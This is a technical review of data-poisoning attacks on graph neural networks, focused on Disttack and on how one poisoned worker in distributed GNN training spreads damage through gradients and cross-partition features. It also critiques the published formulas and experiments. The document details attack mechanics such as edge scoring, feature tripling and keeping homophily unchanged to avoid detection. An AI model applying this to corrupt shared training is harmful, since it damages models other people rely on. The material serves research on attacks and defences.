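Zügner and Günnemann's method, Metattack, treats the adjacency matrix $A$ as if it were a setting of the training process, like the step size. The attacker trains a *surrogate model*, a stand-in for the victim's model, for $T$ steps. Every step uses $A$, so the final weights $\theta_T$ depend on it, and differentiating back through all the steps gives the meta-gradient:

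$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{atk}}{dA} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{atk}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{atk}}{\partial \theta_T}\cdot\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}$$

The first term is the direct effect of an edge on the output with the weights held fixed. The second is the edge's effect through the weights the model learns.

Metattack multiplies the meta-gradient of each pair by $1-2a$, where $a$ is the pair's entry in the matrix. This factor is $+1$ for a missing edge and $-1$ for an existing one, because adding an edge raises the entry and removing one lowers it. The algorithm flips the pair predicted to do the most damage, retrains the surrogate from scratch, and repeats until it has used its budget of changes. With 100 training steps per round, 399 changes take about 40,000 steps.

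On Cora-ML, changing 5% of the links raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5%. When Zügner and Günnemann dropped the second term, the error rate reached only 17.2%, so most of the damage comes through the learned weights. Even a random rule that removes links within classes and adds links between them did more damage than this reduced attack, raising the error rate to 18.0%.

This matters for distributed training because all workers share the weights. In another test, weights trained on a version of Cora-ML with a quarter of its edges changed were 52% accurate on the clean graph, compared with 85% for weights trained on clean data. Erdogan and colleagues found a much weaker effect with a different attack and a 5% budget. A GCN's accuracy on Cora fell from 75% to 68% when the test nodes joined the graph only after training, compared with a fall from 78% to 46% when they were part of the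 poisoned graph. The smaller drop may be the better guide to what one worker can do, since a worker can't rewire test nodes in other partitions.

In Metattack, the attacker normally knows the whole graph. Zügner and Günnemann also tested it with an attacker who could see only 30% of the nodes, and copied the resulting changes into the full graph. With a 10% budget, the error rate on Cora-ML rose to 21.2%, compared with 34.5% when the attacker knew the whole graph. This attacker still had more information than a single worker would, because the visible part included every labelled node.

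### Why the older methods run out of memory

Metattack stores a value for every pair of nodes, because any pair might gain an edge, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. It also has to keep the weights from all $T$ training steps. Zügner and Günnemann put the limit at roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary GPU. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues report in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) that a dense attack like this needs about 20 GB on PubMed, a citation graph with 19,717 nodes. Reddit has about 12 times as many nodes, so the same attack would need about 140 times as much memory, or 2.8 TB.

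*Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2020) introduced SGA, a method that attacks one node at a time. SGA extracts only the nodes that can affect the target's prediction, which are those within two edges of the target for a two-layer model. It also adds a few outside nodes from the class the model is most likely to confuse with the target's. It then adds or removes edges in this subgraph one by one, using gradients from a simplified surrogate model. On PubMed this took 0.02 seconds per target, compared with 39.5 seconds for an earlier method, Nettack. On Reddit the stored subgraph took up 14 MB, and a GCN retrained on the changed graph classified only 5.4% of the targets correctly, down from 93.6%.

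Zhang and colleagues, however, estimate that SGA would need 500 GB on Reddit, and it crashed when they ran it. The two accounts probably differ because the tasks do. Damaging a whole model requires attacking many targets. Zhang and colleagues also used a denser version of Reddit, with an average of 492 links per node instead of 100. At that density, about 242,000 two-step paths start from a node, more than the graph has nodes, so a two-hop subgraph may be nearly the whole graph.

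Geisler and colleagues had already found another way to save memory. Their attack searches a random block of node pairs, keeps the promising ones and replaces the rest with new random pairs, so its memory use depends on the size of the block. They ran it against trained models, on a graph of 2.5 million nodes, and Erdogan and colleagues later adapted it to poisoning. Zhang and colleagues left the attack out of their comparison, which makes their case that existing attacks can't scale look stronger than it is.

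### MetaDist

More recent work has improved the choice of edges. *Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of Metattack. Most node labels are unavailable to Metattack, so it predicts them once, on the clean graph, and never updates them. Its loss function also gives the largest gradients to nodes the model already misclassifies, which wastes part of the attack budget.

Their method, MetaDist, uses two surrogates. A "teacher" starts out trained on the clean graph, and a "student" retrains on the changed graph in every round. The attack looks for the edge that will push the student's predictions furthest from the teacher's. For one node, it measures the distance as

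$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

where $q_c$ and $p_c$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to class $c$. This measure has its largest gradients where the student is undecided, so the budget goes to nodes that a small change can tip over. After each round the teacher takes one small training step with the student's gradient, which keeps its predictions usable as the graph changes.

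With 5% of edges changed, MetaDist lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 82.8% to 67.2%, while Metattack lowered it to 75.2%. MetaDist changes only edges, makes all its changes before the victim trains, and still relies on a meta-gradient for the adjacency matrix. Peng and Xu tested it on a single GPU with graphs of a few thousand nodes.

### Disttack's one-hop subgraphs

Zhang and colleagues start from the same two-level formula, but their algorithm solves an easier problem. It trains a surrogate, holds the weights fixed, and computes how the attack loss responds to changes in edges and features. This gives only the direct term of the meta-gradient, which barely worked on its own in Zügner and Günnemann's test. However, Disttack is meant to cause damage in a different way, by making the poisoned worker's gradient abnormally large during training so that gradient synchronisation spreads the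 effect.

To save time and memory, Disttack samples only the direct neighbours of a target node, including neighbours that belong to other workers. On Reddit this means about 492 nodes per target on average, whereas two hops could take in most of the graph's 232,965 nodes. Zhang and colleagues give the running time as

$$O\left(N\,(|A|\,d + M)\right)$$

for a subgraph with $N$ nodes, $|A|$ edges, $M$ features per node and average degree $d$. For SGA they give $O\left((|A|+M)^2\,d^k N\right)$, where $k$ is the number of hops. The saving has a price, because a two-layer model also depends on edges one step further out, and Disttack doesn't consider them.

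Staying close to the training nodes is probably still sensible. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective* that gradient-based poisoning puts nearly all its changes around the training nodes. This can be a weakness if the attacker is wrong about which nodes those are. Zhan and Pei (2024) report in *Dealing with the Unevenness* that training on the validation set instead made such attacks much less effective. An attacker inside a worker is less exposed to this problem, because the worker draws its own training nodes.

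Disttack removes edges but does not add them, so on Reddit it needs gradients for the 115 million existing edges rather than all 27 billion pairs of nodes. Leaving out additions may rule out the most harmful kind of change, since about 80% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were additions, mostly between nodes of different classes.

### Scoring edges in a five-node subgraph

Disttack gives each existing edge a score and removes edges on the basis of it:

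$$S = A \odot \left(\nabla_A \mathcal{L}_{atk} + \lambda_{comm}\, C\right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matrices entry by entry, so pairs without an edge score zero. $C$ is $+1$ for a cut edge and $-1$ for an edge within one worker's partition, and $\lambda_{comm}$ sets how much this counts. (The published formula has the symbol for the subgraph where the gradient stands here, but only a gradient makes sense in that place.)

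Suppose node 1 is the target and has four neighbours. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 belong to the poisoned worker, and nodes 4 and 5 to another. Each has one feature, and in order these are 1, 2, 1, 1 and −1. A very simple model adds up the features of the target and its neighbours, which gives 4. The correct output is 5, and the error is half the squared difference, or 0.5. The attack loss is minus this error, and its gradient for each edge works out as the neighbour's feature. With $\lambda_{comm} = 1$, the scores are:

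| Edge | Gradient of attack loss | Worker term | Score | Error if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 1–3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1–4 | 1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1–5 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Using the gradient alone, the edge to node 2 would rank first, and removing it does the most damage. With the worker term, the edge to node 4 ranks first, although removing it does less than half as much damage. The edge to node 5 ties with the edge to node 3, even though removing it would make the prediction perfect. A smaller $\lambda_{comm}$ would distort the ranking less.

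Zhang and colleagues justify the worker term with earlier research in which edges between machines could make distributed training less accurate than training on one machine. But if these edges reduce accuracy, an attacker has reason to leave them in place. The term makes more sense if accuracy falls because partitioned training already uses these edges poorly, so that removing them loses still more information. They report no runs without the term, so their results don't show whether it helps.

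### Multiplying features by −1 or 3

Disttack changes a node's features with the rule

$$X' = X \cdot \left(1 - 2\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_X \mathcal{L}_{atk})\right)$$

where sgn is $+1$ for a positive gradient and $-1$ for a negative one. The factor in brackets is therefore either −1 or 3. A feature of 0.5 becomes −0.5 or 1.5, and only a feature that is zero or has a zero gradient stays the same.

Disttack's rule makes large changes to features and sets no limit on their size. Attacks on continuous features normally limit how far any value can move. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) writes this limit as $\|X'-X\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, so no feature may change by more than $\epsilon$. The factor in Disttack's rule looks like Metattack's $1-2a$, which works for edges because $a$ can only be 0 or 1. Applied to a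 feature that can only be 0 or 1, Disttack's rule would turn a 1 into −1 or 3, neither of which is allowed.

The rule also moves negative features in the wrong direction. If the gradient is negative, the attacker wants to raise the feature, because that lowers the attack loss. Tripling a feature of 0.5 raises it to 1.5, but tripling −0.5 lowers it to −1.5. Many graphs have features from text embeddings, which often contain negative values.

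The tripling may still account for much of the attack's strength. In the earlier example of three accounts, tripling C's complaints would raise the gradient from 1 to 9. If the rule applies again in every iteration, as in the pseudocode, a feature whose gradient stays negative would be 243 times its original size after five iterations. An operator would notice this just by checking the range of the features. Zhang and colleagues don't report separate results for edge changes and feature changes. Zügner and Günnemann, using binary features on the CiteSeer graph, found that using part of a 10% budget for feature changes did slightly less damage than using it all for edge changes.

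### Keeping the homophily distribution unchanged

Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share labels or features. An attack that disturbs it is easy to counter, because a defence can delete edges between nodes that have little in common. Chen and colleagues showed this for attacks that add fake nodes to a graph, and proposed that attackers should keep homophily close to normal. They define the homophily of node $u$ as

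$$h_u = \mathrm{sim}\left(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(u)} \frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}},\; X_u\right)$$

where $\mathcal{N}(u)$ is the set of its neighbours, $d$ is the degree, and sim is usually cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones.

Disttack adds a penalty to the attack loss for changing the distribution of homophily across the graph, but uses a different measure:

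$$h_u = \left\|(a_u, X_u)\right\|_2, \qquad a_u = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u}} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(u)} X_j \sqrt{d_j}$$

Zhang and colleagues describe this measure as simpler and say it gives more influence to suspicious nodes. It multiplies a neighbour's features by the square root of the neighbour's degree, whereas Chen and colleagues' measure divides by it. A neighbour with 100 links therefore counts ten times as much as one with a single link, rather than a tenth as much.

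A bigger problem is that the length of a vector doesn't measure similarity. Suppose two nodes are linked only to each other and both have the feature 1. Disttack's measure gives $\sqrt{2}$ for each. If the attack flips one feature to −1, both values stay at $\sqrt{2}$, whereas cosine similarity drops from 1 to −1. If the brackets instead mean a product of the two vectors, its absolute value is 1 both before and after the flip. The measure therefore doesn't detect a complete reversal, one of the two changes that Disttack's feature rule makes. It does detect tripling, which cosine similarity doesn't in this one-feature example.

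### Where the formulas and the pseudocode disagree

The formulas combine gradients of the *training* loss, while the pseudocode uses gradients of the *attack* loss, which have the opposite sign because Zhang and colleagues define the attack loss as minus the model's error. With the training loss, the edge to node 5 would get the top score in the five-node example, and removing it would make the prediction perfect. The table above follows the pseudocode and takes the highest scores to mark the edges to remove, since the attack works under that reading. According to the accompanying text, however, a negative gradient of the attack loss marks an edge whose removal may harm the victim, which in the example is again the edge to node 5.

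The pseudocode omits the homophily penalty and its weight, though the attack loss may be meant to include them. The text describes finding one element of a feature vector to change, but the rule changes the whole vector. The pseudocode gives no threshold or budget for edges, so it doesn't determine how many the attack removes.

The stated time complexity is also incomplete. In the pseudocode, the attacker finds the surrogate's best weights again in every iteration, which would normally mean training it fully each time, but the complexity has no term for this. Zhang and colleagues have released their code, which presumably settles these points, but someone building the attack from the paper alone would have to guess at several of them.

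### What the attacker needs access to

Training a surrogate requires features, labels and edges from a graph like the victim's. A worker's partition supplies these, at least for its own share of the graph. In DistDGL, the worker also holds a full copy of the real model in memory, which would be a better guide than a surrogate. A surrogate suits an attacker who can only edit files and so can't access that copy.

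The attacker also needs the features of nodes on other workers to sample them as neighbours, and must know which worker holds each node to compute the worker term in the edge score. A running DistDGL worker can access both, but one partition's files don't contain the features of nodes that belong to other partitions.

The most demanding requirement is the ability to change data during training. Erdogan and colleagues define graph poisoning as happening before training starts, as do Peng and Xu. Bouaziz and colleagues let their poisoner prepare new images at every step, and acknowledge that this assumes far more interaction with the model than is traditional. Disttack needs the same access because it recomputes its changes in every iteration.

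An attacker who can do this must run a program on the worker or control whatever feeds it data. In that position, they could often send an invented gradient directly, and they lose much of the stealth that makes poisoning attractive. The worker still computes its gradients correctly, so it counts as poisoned rather than Byzantine, though the case is borderline.

Zhang and colleagues' overview of the framework can also be read as requiring less of the attacker. It describes an attack stage that produces the altered samples, which are then injected into one worker's training data. If the samples stayed fixed after that, write access to one partition might be enough, provided the attacker could also get the neighbours' features. Zhang and colleagues don't compare the two versions, so it is unclear how much of the damage an attacker could do with a single edit before training.

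## How much accuracy one poisoned worker cost in tests

The Disttack paper appears to contain the only published measurements of how much one poisoned worker reduces accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained five kinds of GNN on four graphs, used the attack to change one worker's share of the training data, and compared the resulting accuracy with that of clean runs. The drop in accuracy ranged from about six percentage points to nearly total.

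### Four graphs on one server

The experiments all ran on a single Linux server with four NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Zhang and colleagues split the training data into N equal shares, gave one to each worker, and attacked one worker. They don't state N, but with four GPUs it was probably four, in which case the attacker controlled a quarter of the training data. Each accuracy figure is the average of five runs.

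Flickr is a graph of 89,250 images, linked if they share properties such as location or tags. Arxiv has 169,343 scientific papers in 40 classes. Reddit has 232,965 posts in 41 classes, with two posts linked if the same user commented on both. Reddit-SV is a sparse version of Reddit with the same posts but 23 million edges instead of 115 million. Its edge count matches that of PyTorch Geometric's standard *Reddit2* dataset.

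The paper's description of Flickr appears to contain a copying error. It lists 225,270 edges and 50 features per node, but *GraphSAINT* (2019), which the paper cites as its source for the data, and PyTorch Geometric's *Dataset Cheatsheet* both give 899,756 edges and 500 features. The wrong numbers are the figures for PPI, a protein graph directly above Flickr in the dataset table of *Federated Graph-based Networks with Shared Embedding* (2022). The experiments probably used the normal Flickr graph, but the paper's average of 2.52 links per node is based on the wrong edge count. The correct average is about 10.

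Two of the four baseline attacks are simple. RA adds or removes edges at random, and DICE removes edges between nodes with the same label and adds them between nodes with different labels. The other two are Metattack and SGA. All four changed the same single share as Disttack did.

Zhang and colleagues allowed every baseline as many changes as Disttack made, but they don't say how many that was or how they counted them. The counting method matters because one change can be much bigger than another. Disttack's feature rule rewrites a node's whole feature vector, which has 602 numbers on Reddit, while RA and DICE change one edge at a time.

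It's also unclear how they ran Metattack on Reddit, because the full method would need far more memory than the 80 GB on each GPU. A passing remark about Metattack's use of "the whole subgraph structure" suggests that they applied it to a smaller piece of the graph, in which case the baseline was not quite the published method.

### Accuracy with and without the attack

The table compares clean distributed training with training in which Disttack poisoned one share. SGC, GAT, GIN and GraphSAGE are alternatives to the GCN.

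| Graph | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under Disttack (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | GCN | 50.1 | 42.3 | 7.8 |
| Flickr | SGC | 47.8 | 41.9 | 5.9 |
| Flickr | GAT | 50.8 | 37.8 | 13.0 |
| Flickr | GIN | 50.0 | 44.1 | 5.9 |
| Flickr | GraphSAGE | 53.8 | 47.2 | 6.6 |
| Sparse Reddit | GraphSAGE | 64.1 | 46.3 | 17.8 |
| Reddit | GAT | 94.0 | 83.3 | 10.7 |
| Reddit | GraphSAGE | 92.8 | 78.3 | 14.5 |

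The damage was greatest on Arxiv. Disttack reduced accuracy to 16.5% for SGC, 17.1% for GCN, 33.3% for GAT, 42.7% for GIN and 44.4% for GraphSAGE. Under DICE, a much weaker attack, the five models scored between 57.8% and 69.9%. Always choosing the most common class would be more accurate than the 2.5% expected from guessing at random among the 40 classes, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how accurate that would be for any of the graphs. It's therefore hard to tell whether a GCN at 17.1% has learned anything useful.

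Accuracy on Arxiv seems to fall easily in these tests, whatever the attack. Metattack reduced one of the five models to 22.4% accuracy there, and SGA reduced one to 25.4%.

On Flickr, Disttack, which is specialised for distributed training, lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 7.8 points. Metattack, an older method designed for a single machine, lowered it by 3.6 points when used to poison one worker's share. The gap was also wide for GCN on Reddit, where accuracy was 86.5% after Metattack and 67.7% after Disttack. For GraphSAGE on sparse Reddit, however, the two attacks were almost equal, with losses of 16.8 points from Metattack and 17.8 from Disttack.

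The accuracy without poisoning in that comparison is suspiciously low. GraphSAGE reached 92.8% on the full Reddit graph but only 64.1% on the sparse one, although the posts, features and classes are the same and a post in the sparse graph still has about 100 neighbours. The clean model may have been badly tuned or its training stopped too early, which might make it easier to disrupt than a well-trained model.

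The abstract says that Disttack "amplifies the model accuracy degradation by 2.75×" and is 17.33 times as fast "on average". According to the body of the paper, 2.75 is the largest improvement in any test, from the comparison with SGA on GAT and Arxiv, though the abstract could easily be read as giving an average. The conclusion says "up to". The paper gives no formula for the figure, and it can't be a plain ratio of accuracy points lost, because GCN on Flickr lost 7.8 points under Disttack and 2.4 under SGA, a ratio of 3.2, which is higher than the stated maximum.

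The results don't include a measure of how much the five runs differed. Random edge changes left GAT on Reddit at 95.0%, a point above its clean distributed score, so differences of about a point are probably noise. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), which re-tests published attacks, reports a spread with every average, and some spreads are larger than the averages, such as 2.67 ± 3.68 and 2.13 ± 4.31 for SGA. SGA attacks individual nodes, so its results should vary more than accuracy over a whole graph. The biggest losses under Disttack are surely too large to be noise, but the ranking of models that lost 5.9 and 6.6 points means very little.

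### Differences between models and graphs

GAT, the graph attention network, lost the most on Flickr. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its attention mechanism may magnify the effect of poisoned features. A GCN fixes the weight of each neighbour by counting links, whereas GAT calculates it from the features of both nodes. Chen and Zhou (2025), in *VGFL-SA*, write the weight of neighbour $j$ for node $i$ as

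$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(\text{LeakyReLU}\left(a^T[Wh_i \,\|\, Wh_j]\right)\right)}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \exp\left(\text{LeakyReLU}\left(a^T[Wh_i \,\|\, Wh_k]\right)\right)}$$

Here $h_i$ is the feature vector of node $i$, $W$ and $a$ are trainable, and $\|$ joins two vectors end to end. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. Each neighbour gets a raw score, and the exponentials turn the scores into weights that add up to 1.

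Suppose a node has three neighbours with raw scores of 1, so that each has a weight of one third. If an attacker triples one neighbour's features and its score rises to 3, its weight becomes

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+2e} \approx 0.79$$

That neighbour now supplies most of the node's new value, and its features are also three times as large as before. In a GCN, the neighbour's weight would have stayed the same.

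The mechanism is plausible, but the results on the other graphs don't fit it. On Arxiv, GAT kept about twice as much accuracy as GCN and SGC, and on Reddit it lost less accuracy than GraphSAGE.

On Flickr, GraphSAGE had the highest accuracy both before and after the attack, but it lost slightly more accuracy than SGC and GIN. Zhang and colleagues call it relatively robust and think that combining messages iteratively may protect it, but every GNN with more than one layer does this.

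The paper attributes the spread of the attack's influence to linear activation functions in all the models except SGC. This is probably reversed, because SGC (Simple Graph Convolution) is a GCN without the nonlinear functions between layers, which makes it the linear model of the five. Linearity doesn't predict the outcome in any case, since SGC had the lowest accuracy of the five under attack on Arxiv (16.5%) and the highest on Reddit (88.0%).

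No model was consistently safest. GIN, which sums neighbours' values instead of averaging them, had the second-highest accuracy under attack on Flickr and Arxiv but the lowest on both versions of Reddit (59.2% on the full graph and 36.6% on the sparse one). Sums grow with the number of neighbours, so the difference may be related to graph density, but five models on four graphs are too few to tell.

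The graph's density helps explain why the simple attacks failed on Reddit. A post has 492 neighbours on average, so adding or removing one barely changes their combined value. Random edge changes lowered GraphSAGE's accuracy by only 1.6 points. Disttack also multiplies features by −1 or 3, and having many neighbours offers less protection if an attack changes many of them at once.

### Gradient norms over 250 epochs

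To show that the damage passes through gradient synchronisation, Zhang and colleagues recorded the $\ell_2$ norm (length) of each worker's gradient while training a two-layer GCN for 250 epochs. They plotted the attacked worker's norm minus the clean workers' average. They say the workers' norms tend to converge towards their mean in normal training, so this difference should stay small.

Disttack raised the attacked worker's norm above the others, and by more than any other attack did. On sparse Reddit, the norm rose in pulses about every ten epochs. The paper doesn't explain the interval. The regularity suggests a schedule, perhaps for making new changes to the data, although the pseudocode would make changes in every iteration. The difference also didn't fade as training continued, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the model can't recover from the attack through further training.

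Because the workers' gradients are averaged, one worker can outweigh several others only if its gradient is large. But the norm measures only the gradient's size, and the curves don't show its direction. A large gradient that points the same way as the honest ones would speed up training or make it overshoot. A plot of the angle between the poisoned gradient and the honest mean would have tested the proposed mechanism much better.

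The baselines SGA and Metattack barely changed the gradient norms on Arxiv, yet each reduced one of the five models to about 25% accuracy or less on that graph. Severe damage therefore probably does not require an abnormally large gradient. The norm curves cover only the GCN, so a firmer conclusion would need curves for the other models.

The pulses weaken the claim that the attack is unnoticeable, because an operator who logged each worker's gradient norm would have a good chance of seeing them.

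### Homophily and running time

The evidence for that claim is a comparison of homophily distributions before and after each attack. The distribution stayed close to the clean graph's on all four datasets under Disttack, while Metattack and SGA shifted it noticeably.

This is a weak test because Disttack's objective already penalises changes to the distribution, so the experiment mostly confirms that the optimisation worked. The measure can also miss a complete reversal of a node's features. Zhang and colleagues didn't run a detector or check the range of the features, where tripled values should stand out.

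The tests also measured how much time and memory the attacks needed. Over 100 epochs on Reddit, Disttack was almost 10 times as fast as Metattack, and on sparse Reddit it was up to 89.64 times as fast as SGA. It needed 12 GB of memory on the full Reddit graph, where SGA ran out of memory and crashed.

The average speed-up of 17.33 depends heavily on that one comparison with SGA. Two baselines on four graphs make eight comparisons, or seven without the crash. If 17.33 is an ordinary mean over those seven, the other six average only about 5. That still saves useful time, but the memory figure matters more in practice because it means the attack fits on an ordinary GPU.

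None of these timings measures how much longer the victim has to train. Zhang and colleagues report no accuracy curves or time to convergence, and they don't say how long the models in the accuracy tables trained. If they stopped every run after the same number of epochs, the attacked models might have recovered some of the lost accuracy with more training.

### The missing control

The largest gap in the design is that no run leaves out the poisoned worker's data. Poisoning one worker's data lowers accuracy in two ways. The model loses whatever it would have learned from that data, and the bad gradients undo part of what it learns from the other workers. The difference between the clean and attacked scores gives only the combined effect.

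Suppose there were four workers, and a GCN trained on Flickr with only the three clean shares of the data reached 49.5%. Then 0.6 of the 7.8 points lost under Disttack would come from the missing data and 7.2 from active harm by the poisoned worker. An operator who found that worker and switched it off would recover nearly all the lost accuracy. If the three clean shares gave only 43%, the attack would be hardly worse than a worker failure, and switching the worker off would gain less than a point.

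The control would also show the highest accuracy that a defence based on excluding the poisoned worker could reach, because even a system that detects the worker perfectly and excludes it from the start trains only on the remaining shares. Without that number, nobody can say how much accuracy a detector could recover on these graphs.

Losing one share of the training data is very unlikely to explain a GCN's fall to 17.1% accuracy on Arxiv. The control matters more for the losses of six to eight points on Flickr, though there is some reason to think that missing data would account for little of them. In *Simplifying Distributed Neural Network Training on Massive Graphs*, Zhu, Reganti and colleagues (2024) trained on graphs with up to 1.3 billion edges and matched or beat the best existing methods while using less training data. However, their aim was speed, and their system combines whole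 models rather than gradients at each step, so this is only weak evidence.

A careful experiment would exclude the worker in two ways. One variant would remove its nodes from the graph. In the other, the worker would send no gradients, but other workers could still use its clean nodes as neighbours. Comparing the accuracy of the two would show how much of the value of the worker's share comes from its labels and how much from its links to the rest of the graph.

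### Cluster size and the test graph

The experiments don't vary the number of workers either. In a larger cluster, one poisoned worker needs a larger gradient to cancel the others, and it holds less of the data (a sixteenth with 16 workers, a quarter with four). The damage would probably shrink as the cluster grows, but Disttack's gradients may be large enough to make up for some of the difference. Runs with 2, 4, 8 and 16 workers would show how the damage changes, and they would take little compute on a graph as small as Flickr. The existing figures are weak evidence about clusters of the size that companies use for graphs with billions of nodes.

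Zhang and colleagues also don't say which version of the graph they tested the finished models on. If the test graph still contained the altered features and missing edges, that bad input would have caused some of the models' mistakes, regardless of training. In earlier research on single machines, the measured damage was several times greater when the test nodes were part of the poisoned graph. An operator whose other machines hold clean data would want to know the accuracy on a clean graph.

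The server was an easy setting for the attacker because four GPUs in one machine exchange data quickly and don't depend on a network. The paper doesn't say whether it used METIS or any other method to partition the graph. It tests no defences, not even a limit on the size of a worker's gradient.

### Replications and follow-up work

No one seems to have independently replicated Disttack, even though its code is public and the paper appeared more than two years ago, at the Euro-Par conference in 2024. Chen and Zhou mention it in one sentence of their survey of related work. Their own attack also poisons a single participant, but in vertical federated learning, where the participants hold the same nodes but different features for them. It changes edges before training starts and doesn't need labels.

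The closest newer attack is FedShift, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026). Before training begins, it makes a hidden change to part of the data. This change moves the model's representation of certain graphs towards a chosen class without quite reaching it. FedShift uses several malicious participants in federated graph learning, so its results cannot be used to check the figures for one poisoned worker in a cluster.

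## How poisoned data reaches the other workers across partition boundaries

Zhang and colleagues designed Disttack to spread damage through the poisoned worker's gradient. Poisoned data can also leave the partition because honest workers need some of it to compute their own gradients. An honest worker that uses this data sends a corrupted gradient.

When training on images or text, poisoned data normally has no route from one worker to another, because a worker with clean samples computes a clean gradient no matter what the other workers hold. But Zheng and colleagues note that computing the value of a single node in a graph means reading data from hundreds of neighbours.

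### From a cut edge to an honest gradient

In the earlier example of three bank accounts, A and B are on worker 1, which is honest, and C is on worker 2, across a cut edge. A is the only labelled account, and its correct output is 0. An attacker has changed C's number of complaints from 6 to 18 in worker 2's data.

When worker 1 draws A as a target node, its sampling reaches C through B, so it requests C's feature from worker 2 and receives 18. In the first message-passing layer, B's value becomes $18/\sqrt{6} \approx 7.35$ instead of 2.45. In the second, A's output becomes 3 instead of 1. The error rises from 0.5 to 4.5, and the gradient for the second layer's weight rises from 1 to 9.

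If $x$ is C's feature and the two trainable weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are positive, the gradient for $w_2$ is

$$w_2\left(\frac{w_1 x}{6}\right)^2 \quad \text{for } x > 0$$

It therefore grows with the square of the false value. If $x$ is negative, as when the attacker changes 6 to −6, B's first-layer value is negative, ReLU turns it into zero, and worker 1 gets a gradient of zero from A. In this example, Disttack's factor of 3 would therefore inflate the honest gradient, and its factor of −1 would reduce it to zero.

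False edges can cross the boundary too. If worker 1 also needs C's neighbours, DistDGL sends the request to the machine that owns C, and that machine samples them from its own records. Labels don't cross this way, because each DistDGL worker trains only on target nodes from its own partition. An attacker who can change only labels can therefore affect the other workers only through gradients.

### Why n − f clean gradients may not exist

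Robust aggregators assume that at least $n-f$ of the gradients are clean. If one poisoned worker's false features reach the other workers, there may be no clean gradients.

Let $h$ be the mean that the $n-1$ honest workers would have produced from clean data, and let $\delta_i$ be the error that false remote data adds to the gradient of honest worker $i$. Their actual mean is then

$$h + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\delta_i$$

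An aggregator that recovered this mean perfectly would still include the average error. Suppose three honest workers each hold a pair of accounts like A and B, connected to the same account C. All three send 9 instead of 1, so the median is 9 whatever the fourth worker sends. Errors in different directions could partly cancel, but workers that read the same popular nodes will probably make similar errors.

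Leaving the poisoned worker's gradient out of the average doesn't stop poisoned data from reaching other workers if the worker's machine still supplies them with features. The operator would also have to withdraw the partition's data, and honest workers would then lose all the neighbouring nodes in that partition, including clean ones.

### How many target nodes touch the poisoned partition

Suppose a two-layer model samples 10 neighbours for each target node and 10 more for each of those, making 110 draws. If each draw has a 1% chance of landing in the poisoned partition, independently of the others, the share of target nodes with at least one such draw is

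$$1 - 0.99^{110} \approx 0.67$$

The poisoned partition supplies only 1% of the draws, but 67% of target nodes draw at least one node from it. *Grappa* (Xu, Siebenbrunner and Bindschaedler, 2026) used sampling limits of 25 and 10 for two-layer models. These limits allow up to 275 draws per target node, which raises the share to 94%. With the paper's three-layer limits of 15, 10 and 5, the share exceeds 99.9%. A batch of 1,000 target nodes would almost always contain some that draw from the poisoned partition.

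Real draws are not independent. With METIS partitions, a target near the boundary of an honest partition may reach the poisoned one many times, while a target deep inside may never reach it. If 10% of the draws were poisoned for a tenth of the targets and none were for the rest, the overall average would still be 1%, but only about 10% of targets would be affected.

The 1% itself may be too low for a small cluster. Xu and colleagues give the volume of neighbour data, in megabytes, that crosses partition boundaries during one epoch of a three-layer model:

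| Graph | Partitioning | 2 partitions | 4 partitions | 8 partitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Random | 6,106 | 9,216 | 10,832 |
| Reddit | METIS | 3,264 | 5,180 | 5,512 |
| ogbn-products | Random | 21,448 | 32,160 | 37,682 |
| ogbn-products | METIS | 5,000 | 10,120 | 11,072 |

These figures are labelled as traffic per partition, but they may be totals for the whole cluster. The random rows grow almost exactly in proportion to the share of a node's neighbours that lie on other machines (1/2, 3/4 and 7/8), which is how total traffic should grow.

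With eight partitions, METIS cuts traffic to 51% of its level under random partitioning on Reddit and to 29% on ogbn-products. If traffic is proportional to draws, roughly 45% of draws on Reddit and 26% on ogbn-products still go to other machines. If these are spread evenly over the seven other machines, any single poisoned partition receives about 6% and 4% of all draws, respectively, which is several times the 1% in the example.

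The harm that poisoned data does to another partition depends at least as much on the size of the false values as on the number of targets they reach. In a model that averages neighbours' values, if 100 nodes start with equal values, tripling one node's feature raises the average by only 2%. Five rounds of Disttack's rule could multiply that feature by 243, which would make the average 3.4 times as large.

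### Remote fetching, activations and caches

The way a system moves data between partitions determines how quickly a false value spreads and how long it stays in use. When workers request remote features during training, as in DistDGL and PyG's distributed module, a false value in the stored features and any later correction both take effect at the next request.

Workers in full-graph training exchange hidden-layer values, called activations, which can spread the damage further. An activation from the poisoned partition summarises a whole neighbourhood, so it can carry the influence of nodes that no honest worker reads directly. An honest worker then uses it to compute activations for a third worker. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan et al., 2026) describes a similar problem in language models whose layers are split between machines, where a monitor may flag honest workers for errors that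 began upstream.

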